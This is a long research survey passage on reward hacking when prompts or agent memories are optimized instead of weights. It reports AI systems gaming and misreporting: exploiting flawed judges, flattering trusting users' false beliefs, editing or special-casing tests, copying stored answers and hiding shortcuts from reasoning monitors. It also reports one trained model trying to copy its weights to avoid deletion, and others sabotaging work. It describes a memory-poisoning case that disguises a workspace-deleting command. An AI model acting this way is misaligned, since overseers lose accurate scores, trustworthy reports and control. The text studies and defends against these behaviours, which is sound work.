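Another possible reason is search budget. RL usually makes many more attempts, so it has more chances to find an exploit. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, GRPO used about six times as many rollouts as GEPA. If budget matters, the gap should shrink when both methods get the same number of attempts. SocioHack is consistent with this, since RL's average lead over evolutionary prompting was only about one point when both had 60 attempts. But that is very little RL, so the results don't show whether the methods would stay close over thousands of attempts, when RL has had time to amplify what it finds.

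The number of rollouts is also a poor measure of how hard a method optimizes. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) tested an optimizer that keeps a single prompt and has a teacher model revise it after reading the agent's attempts. It matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games, GRPO did better on some tasks less suited to prompt optimization. Chang and Chen measured task performance, not exploitation, but their result means that two optimizers can learn very different amounts from the same number of attempts.

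Richer feedback could instead make text optimization exploit a scorer sooner. Agrawal and colleagues argue that language is often a better medium for learning than a numerical reward because a model can read what went wrong. The same feedback can also reveal flaws in the scorer. GRPO uses only a numerical reward, so the model has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. A rewriting model that sees the judge's comments or a parser's error message may be able to infer the exploit before any attempt has used it.

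Rich feedback can also prevent an exploit. In the digit puzzle, showing the rewriting model the full correct answer would reveal that the hint was wrong, while showing it only passes and fails would encourage it to recommend copying the hint. More feedback helps the task if it describes the right answer, but helps the exploit if it describes how the scorer behaves.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could run GRPO and GEPA on the same model and flawed scorer, stop both at several equal budgets, and regrade the results with a repaired scorer. They could also run GEPA once with scores alone and once with written feedback. If the gap in exploitation between GRPO and GEPA closed as GEPA's budget grew, that would suggest search budget was the cause. A change in the gap with written feedback would suggest that the information given to the rewriting model mattered. If a gap remained,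 researchers could write the exploit into the notes themselves. If the frozen model then carried it out, GEPA's search had failed to find it. If the model still didn't, the limit would be what text can get it to do.

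## Can a reader find an exploit in the notes and delete it?

Even if optimized text often exploits a scorer, it has an apparent advantage over trained weights because people can read it. The contract company can open its agent's notes, find the line recommending the stock phrase, and delete it. If the company had retrained the model instead, the habit would be spread across billions of weights, and nobody could simply delete it.

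A reader can remove an exploit by deleting it from the notes only if the notes state it clearly enough to recognize and the agent stops using it once the passage is gone. When the weights are frozen and only the notes change, the notes must cause any new behavior, but they can do so without describing it.

### Three rewards with known flaws

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested this idea with GEPA. A popular way to catch reward hacking is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but Siegel and Turpin, writing for Scale AI, report that models often hide reward hacking there. Biddulph and Carroll add that a model can make a one-step decision without writing it down, and that each transcript shows its behavior on only one task. Even if a monitor finds an exploit, it can't directly edit it out of the model.

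An optimized prompt should avoid these problems, because GEPA has to put whatever it learns into the instructions. To find out whether it does, the researchers ran both GEPA and RL in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model earns the reward by following the hint when there is one and answering correctly when there isn't.
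- **Targeted Sycophancy** simulates users who ask about false or speculative ideas. Records of past conversations show that some users follow an AI's advice without question and others are skeptical. The reward favors agreeing with the trusting users' false beliefs.
- **Word Chain** asks the model to link words through familiar phrases, so that "rock" leads to "roll" and "roll" leads to "dice". The model must also criticize its own chain. An LLM judge reads the criticism along with the chain, so a model that admits a weak link may lose points for it.

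The researchers had planted the flaws, so they could measure how often each model exploited them and compare GEPA with RL at similar rates of hacking.

### How often the text describes the exploit

The researchers checked whether GEPA's optimized prompts described the exploit and whether the RL-trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought. "A significant majority" of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described what the model was doing. In all three environments, RL-trained models with similar hacking rates mentioned the exploit less consistently.

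A prompt from Targeted Sycophancy explicitly tells the model to search the user's history for signs of trust. The model should debunk the strange belief if the user consults doctors or lawyers and checks facts, but confirm it, citing security reports or quantum technology, if the user follows advice without review. The RL-trained models' reasoning only sometimes stated that they didn't share a user's delusion, and it very rarely mentioned treating trusting and skeptical users differently.

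The environments favor GEPA in this comparison. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, where they expected the chain of thought to be least informative. They note that reward hacking in coding usually takes planning and so tends to show up in the reasoning. The two checks also differ in scope, since a prompt is a general policy and a chain of thought concerns one case. Biddulph and Carroll argue that this difference is an advantage of reading the prompt, because the reader learns how the agent will treat both kinds of user before it has met either.

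Reading can also reveal a strategy that nobody planted. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) prints the prompts that GEPA wrote for teams of agents, which could use a designated query to get information they needed. With two Qwen models, the agents learned from the prompts to predict that information from visible features of the task, so they could succeed without the query. GEPA's feedback had never included the label they were predicting. The success rate alone wouldn't have revealed this strategy, which matters to anyone who wants the agents to rely on the query.

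The audit by Zeng and colleagues is probably the best evidence that people can find exploits by reading the notes outside a laboratory setup. The single rules they picked out by reading accounted for most of the gains. But the auditors were experts looking for shortcuts, and they tested each rule instead of relying on how it read. A company employee skimming an agent's notes would probably find less.

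### What deletion does to the scores

Once a prompt describes an exploit, a reader can sanitize it by deleting the passages that tell the agent to exploit the scorer. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model do this. In general, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose, and the agent exploited the scorer less often. The prompts also contained legitimate advice, such as how to structure an answer, and much of its benefit remained.

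Biddulph and Carroll found that distracting and unhelpful instructions make a prompt harder to interpret, so they also developed a method that shortens prompts by automatically removing parts that don't contribute to the reward. In the Targeted Sycophancy prompt, it removed rules about bold type and greetings but kept the sorting of users and the two kinds of response. Shortening keeps an exploit that raises the reward, and the exploit then makes up more of what the reader sees, which helps the reader find it.

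The shortened prompt, sanitized as an illustration, tells the model to say that there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and to recommend help such as therapy. This suits an environment where users' ideas are false or speculative. Elsewhere it could do harm, because the original prompt gave this advice only for skeptical users and the edited one gives it for everybody. For example, the model might tell a user who correctly suspects a carbon monoxide leak to see a therapist. An edited prompt needs testing like any other new version, because deleting half of a rule can change the meaning of the rest.

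In the contract example, deleting the stock phrase would lower the agent's score by 20 points and leave its true performance unchanged, because the phrase only adds a few words. The company would see the score drop without any visible improvement, so the deletion could be hard to defend to anyone who trusted the dashboard. In the experiments, the true reward rose because the deleted exploits had made the answers worse.

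If the loop kept running, the phrase would probably come back, because the old judge would still score it highly and the rewriting model could produce it again. Sanitization is therefore best suited to a method like GEPA, which finishes its search before anyone uses the prompt. An agent that keeps learning would need the same deletion repeatedly unless the company also fixed the judge.

Reading the notes can help with that repair. Biddulph and Carroll suggest running GEPA in an environment before using it for RL, checking the resulting prompt for exploits, and fixing the reward. In Hinted MMLU, developers who saw a prompt about following hints would know to remove accidental hints from the questions. In Word Chain, developers who saw a prompt about sounding confident would know to strip the model's commentary before the judge sees the answer. Even a passage that isn't an exploit can reveal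 something about the scorer. The Targeted Sycophancy prompts often included advice to send skeptical users to mental health professionals, because the reward for those users included a criterion about suggesting they talk to a human.

### Learning from a model trained with RL

GEPA makes a few large changes to a prompt, while RL makes many small changes to the weights, so GEPA may miss strategies that RL finds. In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as RL did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, although Biddulph and Carroll think better optimizers could close much of the gap.

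They partly closed it by giving GEPA a teacher. They trained a model with RL on the same task, then showed its responses to the model that rewrites GEPA's prompts. GEPA's prompts improved even when the responses left out the teacher's chain of thought, so the method could also work with a teacher that doesn't reason in writing, or whose reasoning nobody can follow.

A company could use GEPA to study a model it had already trained with RL. It would use the model as the teacher and read the resulting prompt as a summary of what the training had taught. If an exploit appeared in the prompt, that would be a good reason to check the trained model for it. But the summary would be incomplete wherever the prompt still earned less reward than the teacher, so it might leave out an exploit that the model had learned.

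Earning less reward than RL isn't entirely a drawback when the reward is flawed, since RL may have earned some of the extra reward by exploiting the flaws. The gap alone doesn't show how much of the difference is due to real skill and how much to hacking.

### Exploits that the notes don't state

An optimizer doesn't improve the score by writing down something the model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the model was supposed to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but even before any optimization it often avoided losing points by skipping the criticism, so GEPA's prompts didn't need to mention this exploit. Biddulph and Carroll changed the task to require as many objections as possible to each phrase. They suggest that using this approach to test whether an environment encourages hacking may require starting with a model that doesn't already hack.

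Removing an exploit by editing the notes may be difficult, because many of the models that companies use have already been through RL. Deleting text removes only the behavior that the text added. If a model takes shortcuts without any notes, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in Thaman's benchmark, an agent built on it could keep taking them even when its notes contain no exploits.

In a few cases, the sanitizing model also removed the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still caused it. In Hinted MMLU, some hints were fake Python scripts that seemed to grade the answer. A leftover line describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a leftover instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Examples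 of hacked answers can have the same effect, even without any explanation. In all these cases the model still hacked, but less than with the full prompt.

These leftovers work because the frozen model fills in what the text leaves out. A model trained on a lot of conspiracy literature associates those words with the kind of argument that usually surrounds them. A person reading the prompt sees only the words and has to guess the associations.

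Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably catch such phrases by looking for anything odd and considering whether it might be an exploit. That is plausible for the line about the grading script, which has no obvious place in instructions for answering exam questions. Vocabulary that happens to raise a judge's scores is probably harder to catch, because it looks like a harmless choice of style. A lawyer would probably approve of a note asking for "material non-compliance with governing law", and might even think it improved the reviews.

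A reader may also notice an odd passage without knowing what it does. The harmful prompt that Agrawal and colleagues found contained trivia about honey and the Nile. Any reader would find that strange in instructions for a mathematics exam, but few would guess how far the prompt lowered the model's accuracy. Some other optimizers use the model's internal gradients and can produce strings of tokens that look completely random. Biddulph and Carroll never saw an entirely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the rewriting model to produce it.

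### Reading a playbook that keeps growing

The case for human review is strongest when there is one short document to read. Training-Free GRPO's library of 48 lessons would come to about 1,500 words if every lesson kept to the 32-word limit, and a person could read it in six or seven minutes. The 79,000-token ACE playbook that Ye and colleagues built for financial labels is roughly 60,000 words, which would take about four hours to read. An agent that learns from every task could change the playbook before the reader had finished.

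Some of the text in these documents is padding. Singhal and colleagues found that existing optimizers could produce prompts that were 14.7 times as long as the original or had 34% repetitive content. On some tasks, TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters. PrefPO reduced these problems by a factor of three to five, and both human and LLM raters preferred its prompts to TextGrad's. The raters considered how easy each prompt was to understand and modify, and how clear its instructions were. A prompt can do well on all of these and still contain an exploit, so the ratings don't measure how many exploits a human reviewer would find.

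How a method stores its lessons also affects how much there is to review. ACE adds separate bullets, so a reviewer could read only the new ones each day. Dynamic Cheatsheet may rewrite the whole document, so changes can appear anywhere in it. But a reviewer who reads only ACE's new bullets could miss an exploit that arises when a new bullet is combined with an older one. Suppose an agent has one bullet to note whether a customer usually accepts advice, and a month later gains another to match the customer's outlook on uncertain questions. Each sounds like good service, but together they come close to the policy in the Targeted Sycophancy prompt.

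Language models can read faster than people, and security researchers have begun using them to check agents' memories. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) compares methods that include having GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 audit the retrieved memories before the agent sees them. The auditor removes anything manipulative, toxic or incoherent. It could catch an instruction to validate delusions, but it would probably miss the stock phrase, which is none of those things.

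The same paper describes A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning that different memories lead to, rather than their wording, and flags a memory whose reasoning departs from the others. This makes sense if an attacker has slipped a few bad entries into a good memory. But a scoring loop can reward the same exploit on many tasks and write it into many entries. The exploit would then be the consensus, and an honest entry might look like the anomaly.

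Other methods start from a known failure and work backward. In a case described in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker disguises a command that deletes the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent mistakes the rule for a user preference and stores it, then retrieves it in a later session and runs the command. The audit traces the deletion back to the stored entry and then to the outside input. *MemAudit* (2026) also looks for the responsible memories after harm has occurred. It warns that such audits may delete useful entries, including harmless but unusual ones, and that they may fail when a memory contains many bad entries or when nobody has noticed the harm.

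Harm from reward hacking normally goes unnoticed because the exploit is recorded as a success. A contract review that passes because of its vocabulary doesn't prompt an investigation the way a deleted workspace does. These audit methods also target entries planted by an attacker, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would find exploits written by an agent's own loop.

### What happens if notes are selected for looking clean

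The reward in these experiments did not penalize a prompt for describing an exploit, and a plain description was an effective way to get the model to carry it out, so GEPA's optimization did not favor hiding exploits. A company that rejects suspicious notes would favor hiding them, because a version that achieves the same score in more innocent words would survive.

Suppose an optimizer produces 100 versions of the notes that raise the score through an exploit. Eighty state the exploit openly and 20 only hint at it. If a reviewer catches 90% of the open versions and 10% of the disguised ones, 8 open and 18 disguised versions remain. The review is well worth doing, since it removes almost three quarters of the versions. But disguised versions now make up 69% of those that remain, up from 20%, so the same reviewer would catch a smaller share on a second reading. If the optimizer then builds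 on the remaining versions, later ones will tend to disguise the exploit too.

The notes can come to hide an exploit from a reviewer without any intention to deceive, because the process keeps whatever passes review. The pressure would be greater if the rewriting model were also given the reviewer's objections. If the reviewer objected that "this tells the agent to flatter trusting users", the model might drop the strategy or reword it, and rewording it would score higher.

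An analogous case comes from training a model's weights. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

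Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that was not part of any production model. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts grew at the same rate, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The ones the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty itself caused the change.

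The analogy is limited in an important way, because notes have to bring about the behavior in a frozen model. A model with the habit in its weights can stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning and still take it, but making notes vaguer may also make them less effective. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano mostly ignored a one-sentence version of an exploit that it often followed when given a detailed explanation. An exploit that needs that much explanation should be fairly easy to find. The leftover phrases are evidence against this, since a job title or a list of jargon was enough to bring back some of the hacking.

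To measure which effect is stronger, researchers could run GEPA twice on a reward with a known flaw, once with a reviewer who rejects suspicious prompts during the search and once with a reviewer who reads only the final prompt. They would measure how often the agent exploited the flaw when using the prompts each reviewer approved. If the approved prompts from the first search led to more exploitation, selecting for clean notes would have made reading them a less reliable way to find exploits.

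## Do the wider harms of reward hacking carry over from weights to text?

A contract agent that uses a stock phrase to please its judge has learned only a small trick, but a model that learns to cheat a scorer may also start to misbehave in more serious ways that the scorer never rewarded, such as lying to clients or resisting shutdown. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it was first observed in 2025, when models trained to write insecure code also began to give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis. Most of the evidence on whether reward hacking can have the same effect comes from weight training, and it is mixed.

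### Misconduct after training on hacks

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,073 short dialogues about 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each dialogue, a user asks for something like an email and says how they will grade it, for example by looking for polite phrases. The assistant then writes a poor answer that scores well. A filter removed dialogues with harmful or dishonest content.

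The trained models went on to exploit scoring rules they had not seen before, and one tried to cheat in 94% of its chess games. The trained GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about dictatorship and tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. It generally responded in these ways less often than models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice, and training on the coding hacks alone did not produce such responses. The models learned the hacks by imitating examples instead of finding them in their own attempts, as a model in RL has to.

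MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told models about possible hacks, through a prompt or synthetic documents, and then trained them on the company's coding tasks. The models that learned to hack also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

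Attempts to reproduce this result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four open-weight models and six tests of misconduct. The models learned to hack in most runs, but misconduct was inconsistent. Among models that learned about the hacks from a prompt, the four runs they singled out as the worst had average misconduct rates of 4.0% to 6.4%. One model that learned from documents reached 12.8%, mainly because it framed a human colleague in 65% of one test's trials. A comparison model that had no chance to hack had also drifted toward misconduct, which makes the 12.8% rate harder to interpret.

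In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which reward a model for cheating. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. When they told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, it still hacked but scored about the same on misconduct as models that didn't hack.

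Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea before RL, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model came to describe hacking favorably, but its misconduct scores after RL ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had neither the documents nor the prompt. Putting the idea in a sentence of the prompt worked, but 200 million tokens of training did not, so the same message can affect a model very differently depending on whether it is in the text or the weights.

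In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov found that reward hacking led to almost no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B with RL on a wide range of coding tasks, without describing the hacks beforehand. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran its tests with one that always reported success. Yet both models showed almost no misalignment on MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Both can still become misaligned through supervised training on examples. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that RL taught the models a set of tricks rather than a general disposition.

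### Can text do this to a frozen model?

Examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. When the advice appeared as examples of how the assistant responds, the misalignment rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for the financial advice and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice.

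The effect extended to questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. On 35 such questions, the rates were 28.6% and 31.4%. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, for instance, the model recommended cutting off social support.

The same kind of text had different effects on other models. The financial examples produced a gap of 10.9 points in Grok 4.1, but Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

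The results depended heavily on whether the prompt invited the model to continue the behavior. The table shows how often Gemini gave misaligned answers after reading the financial advice in two other formats.

| How the advice appeared | With no request to continue (%) | With a request to continue in the same style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As a log of the assistant's past responses | 3.9 | 52.3 |
| As documents | 0 | 68.0 |

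When the advice was safe instead of reckless, the request to continue had no such effect. The effect therefore occurred only when the model had bad behavior to copy and was asked to continue it.

Memory text usually invites the agent to follow it, because that is its purpose. But Liu and colleagues' examples were openly dangerous, while an exploit like the stock phrase looks harmless. Harmless hacks did lead to other misconduct in GPT-4.1, but only after training on more than a thousand examples. No published experiment appears to have given a frozen model optimized memory text containing an exploit and then tested how the model behaves on unrelated questions.

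The nearest evidence comes from agents that collect experience as they work. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent became much more willing to write malicious code after storing strategies for fixing ordinary bugs. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar change in an agent doing simulated household tasks. All its memories came from harmless tasks, yet the success rate of harmful requests rose sharply early on and never returned to its starting level. Safety was still declining after 800 steps. These experiments suggest that memory can weaken a model's safeguards without any reward hacking, so a study of hacked notes would need to compare them with ordinary notes of the same length.

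### Removing the text

Because the weights are frozen, deleting all of an agent's notes and restoring its original instructions brings back its original behavior. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents with corrupted memories, found that unsafe behavior dropped substantially when researchers removed the memory. Deleting only the lines that describe an exploit is less reliable, since leftover phrases can still trigger it.

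The agent may also have stored exploits outside its notes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that write software tools, store them and reuse them on similar tasks. If one of these tools contained an exploit, deleting the notes would not remove it.

After weight training on exploits, a model may use them without any text prompting it to. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained two models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. The results differed widely between the models. When nobody asked them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in less than 5%.

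### Going back to an earlier version

A company that keeps dated copies of its agent's notes can return to any of them, just as it can return to a model's old weights if it has kept a copy. It can also delete a single lesson from the notes, which it can't do with weights.

Restoring an old version of the notes can recover safety instructions that the optimizer removed, which deleting a bad line can't do. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that a program that keeps memories only for their effect on task performance will gradually lose the ones that matter for safety. Later versions then contain no sign that those memories existed. If the contract agent's notes once told it to send doubtful clauses to a lawyer, and the optimizer dropped that line because it lowered the pass rate, removing the stock phrase wouldn't bring that instruction back.

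Developers who want to repair a model without restoring old weights usually train it further on good behavior. Dubiński and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code. After 10,000 good examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When it was told to answer in a coding format like that of the insecure examples, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for the standard questions.

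Dubiński and colleagues report that more misconduct remained after safety training in MacDiarmid and colleagues' work. The training removed it from tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. A company that ran only the chat-like tests could easily conclude that the misconduct was gone.

### Reaching other tasks and other agents

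Notes can affect any task for which the program loads them. A playbook that the agent reads every time can affect every task, while a memory that supplies only entries similar to the current task should affect fewer. Liu and colleagues' retrieval experiment fits this. Their program retrieved advice from a collection in which half the advice was harmful, and asked Gemini to continue in the same style. On questions about the same topic as the advice, 18.8% of finance answers and 54.5% of sports answers were unsafe. Across the full set of questions, the finance advice produced only 4.5% misaligned answers, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

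Trained weights are present on every task, but their effect may weaken as prompts become less like the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far ordinary prompts lay from the training data in the models' internal representations. In four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.745, so more distant prompts tended to draw less harmful answers. With eight examples of evil answers in the prompt instead of this training, the correlation was +0.429.

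This doesn't show that the effects of text spread more evenly than the effects of training, because distance was measured from the insecure code in both cases and the eight examples had nothing to do with that code. A fair comparison would put the same examples in the prompt and in the training data, then measure distance from those examples.

Text and weights are also shared differently. If a hundred contract agents read one playbook, adding or removing a bad line affects all of them at their next task. All copies of a trained model also share what it has learned, but correcting them requires a new version of the weights. Text can also pass directly between different models, although they may react to it as differently as Gemini and GPT-5.5 did.

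The way a program delivers shared notes may also matter. Liu and colleagues put the reckless financial advice in Grok's own past replies and asked it to continue in the same way, and 35.2% of its answers were misaligned. When they supplied the same text as tool output, the rate was below 2%. Gemini followed the text in both cases. None of these experiments had agents pass an exploit to one another, so we can only infer how quickly one would spread through a shared playbook.

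### From the notes into the weights

Text and weights are no longer cleanly separated if a company trains a model on its agents' work. Suppose the contract company collects thousands of reviews that its agent wrote while using the notes, then trains a new version of the model to write those reviews from the contracts alone. This is called context distillation, a common way to let a model work without a long prompt.

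In the notation used earlier, π_p(y | x) is the probability that the agent writes review y of contract x while reading notes p. Let q(y | x) be the new model's probability of writing it without the notes. Training lowers the average of −log q(y | x) over the collected reviews. With enough of them, that average is

H(π_p) + KL(π_p ‖ q)

where H(π_p), the entropy, measures how varied the agent's reviews are. The entropy doesn't depend on q, so training can only reduce the KL divergence, which reaches zero when q equals π_p. The ideal result is a model that behaves without the notes exactly as the old one behaved with them.

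If 90% of the collected reviews contain the stock phrase, the new model will use it in about 90% of its own. Keeping only the reviews that passed would make this worse. If the judge passes 90% of reviews with the phrase and 50% of those without it, 94% of the remaining reviews contain the phrase. Deleting the notes at this point would not change the new model's reviews, because it never reads the notes.

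Several experiments test parts of this route. *School of Reward Hacks* tests the step from outputs to weights by training GPT-4.1 on hacked answers that GPT-4o wrote. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that some hacking persisted after training on attempts that a model had discovered through reflection. The closest test of the whole route is *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, in which Azarbal and colleagues had a model write code under a prompt that encouraged hacking. They discarded the hacked answers and trained the model on the rest, without the prompt.

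The model became more likely to hack even though it had trained only on correct answers. The reasoning in those answers may be partly responsible. Half of it mentioned test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. A company that screened out every hacked output might therefore still pass on some of the tendency to hack. The prompt was a short instruction written by people, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with notes written by an optimizer.

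Removing the notes from the training examples may also make broader misconduct more likely, because it removes the reason for the behavior. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after training on insecure code that users hadn't requested. Training on the same code did not cause broad misalignment when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Notes that recommend an exploit similarly give a reason for using it, and without them the saved outputs look like cheating that nobody asked for. Applying the insecure-code result to hacked notes is an inference.

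Keeping the notes in the training examples helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with a sentence hinting at a loophole exploited it nearly 100% of the time when the sentence was present and almost never when it was removed. Dubiński and colleagues found less clear-cut results when they trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written under an instruction to be wrong. With that instruction in the prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They saw none under two differently worded instructions, but in other experiments even harmless prompts brought the misconduct back if they resembled the training prompt.

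Hacked outputs can matter even when they make up a small part of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code, which made up 20% of the data. The model then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for a coding format. To undo such training, the contract company would have to return to the old weights and train again without the affected reviews, which is possible only if it recorded which notes its agents were using when they wrote each review.

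## Which safeguards keep the score tied to the task?

The contract company can keep a bad line out of its notes more easily than it can trace every review the line influenced. The right safeguard depends on how the line raises the score. Testing the notes on new contracts can expose a memorized answer, and a judge that doesn't share the scorer's weakness can expose the stock phrase. If the agent can open the file with the lawyers' answers, the remedy is to remove its access.

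### Why new cases don't expose a biased judge

Suppose half of the agent's explanations are sound, whether or not they contain the stock phrase. The judge passes every sound explanation. It also passes 20% of the unsound ones without the phrase and 80% of the unsound ones with it. The pass rate is then 60% without the phrase (50 + 10) and 90% with it (50 + 40).

These percentages don't depend on whether the optimizer has seen the contract, so new contracts will show the same rise from 60% to 90%. Adding more new contracts only makes the misleading figure more precise. With 1,000 of them, the margin of error around 90% is about two points, but still only half of the explanations are sound.

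A lawyer could detect the problem by rereading a random sample of the reviews that passed. Of the explanations that pass, 50 in every 60 are sound without the phrase, compared with only 50 in every 90 with it. In a sample of 30 passes, the lawyer would therefore reject about 5 without the phrase and 13 with it.

### Keeping the agent away from the answers

In some of Wahi's early production runs, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on six test suites, while agents without that access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. New cases would not have exposed the copying if their answers were stored in the same place, and a new judge using the same answer key would have accepted the copied answers.

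Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured a related kind of cheating by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function that identifies prime numbers to reject 7. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the tested inputs and returned the outputs needed to pass.

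Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped the agents from editing them, though the agents could still special-case the tests. Hiding the lawyers' answers from a contract agent shouldn't hurt its performance, because it doesn't need them to do its work.

On a set of shorter tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any test that contradicted the instructions. Prompt wording made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks. An optimizer that scores only ordinary tasks could therefore drop the instruction that reduces cheating without significantly lowering the score.

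A company could check for such a loss by running its agent on impossible tasks with the old notes and the new ones, then investigating any rise in the pass rate. Zhong and colleagues compared prompts that people had written, so their experiment doesn't show how often an optimizer would remove the safeguard.

### PROCTOR's checks on each edit

After the incidents in the production loops, Wahi built a system called PROCTOR, which divides the work of changing an agent's instructions among four roles:

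- The Critic reads failed training cases and diagnoses what went wrong, but may not write new instructions.
- The Optimizer uses the diagnosis to draft an edit.
- The Teacher reads the draft and decides whether it is general, concise and workable.
- The Orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved edits. It is the only role with access to tools and files.

Ordinary code checks each draft before the Teacher sees it. It rejects a draft that adds more than one example or makes more than two edits, or more than five if the Critic has called for restructuring. It also rejects text that tells the agent to open files, search or run commands. Finally, it applies the draft provisionally to confirm that the program can still parse the prompt and that the required output format hasn't changed.

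The Teacher can't overrule these checks. If the Teacher also approves the draft, the Orchestrator applies it and reruns the training cases. It undoes the edit if the pass rate falls and the Optimizer can't repair the damage.

The Teacher also looks for memorization, such as about ten consecutive words copied from a training case, or a name that appears in only one case. This should catch the line about Harlow Logistics. For less obvious lines, Wahi suggests asking whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. A time limit passes if it comes from a published standard but fails if it was inferred from three failed cases, even if the wording is identical, so a reviewer may need to know where a rule came from.

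For suites with at least 20 cases, the Orchestrator sets some aside at the start and keeps the same split throughout the run. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher never see the held-out cases. The Orchestrator sees only their overall pass rate, not which ones failed, and warns if the training rate rises while the held-out rate doesn't. Even a single number can leak information if people repeatedly use it to decide when to stop, so Wahi recommends a final set that nobody has used during development.

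PROCTOR also includes canaries, cases that no honest agent should pass. The idea came from a mistake in one suite, where a case required the agent to flag the period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Agents that copied stored answers passed it, which revealed the copying. A perfect score now triggers an audit. Wahi advises keeping canaries out of the main quality score, because a loop that corrected a canary failure would teach the agent a wrong answer.

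### What PROCTOR caught and what it leaves open

Over about fifty iterations on ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six edits that were later reversed, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading an edit was a poor guide to its effect. Two edits were rejected for having too many examples because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three while the code allowed one.

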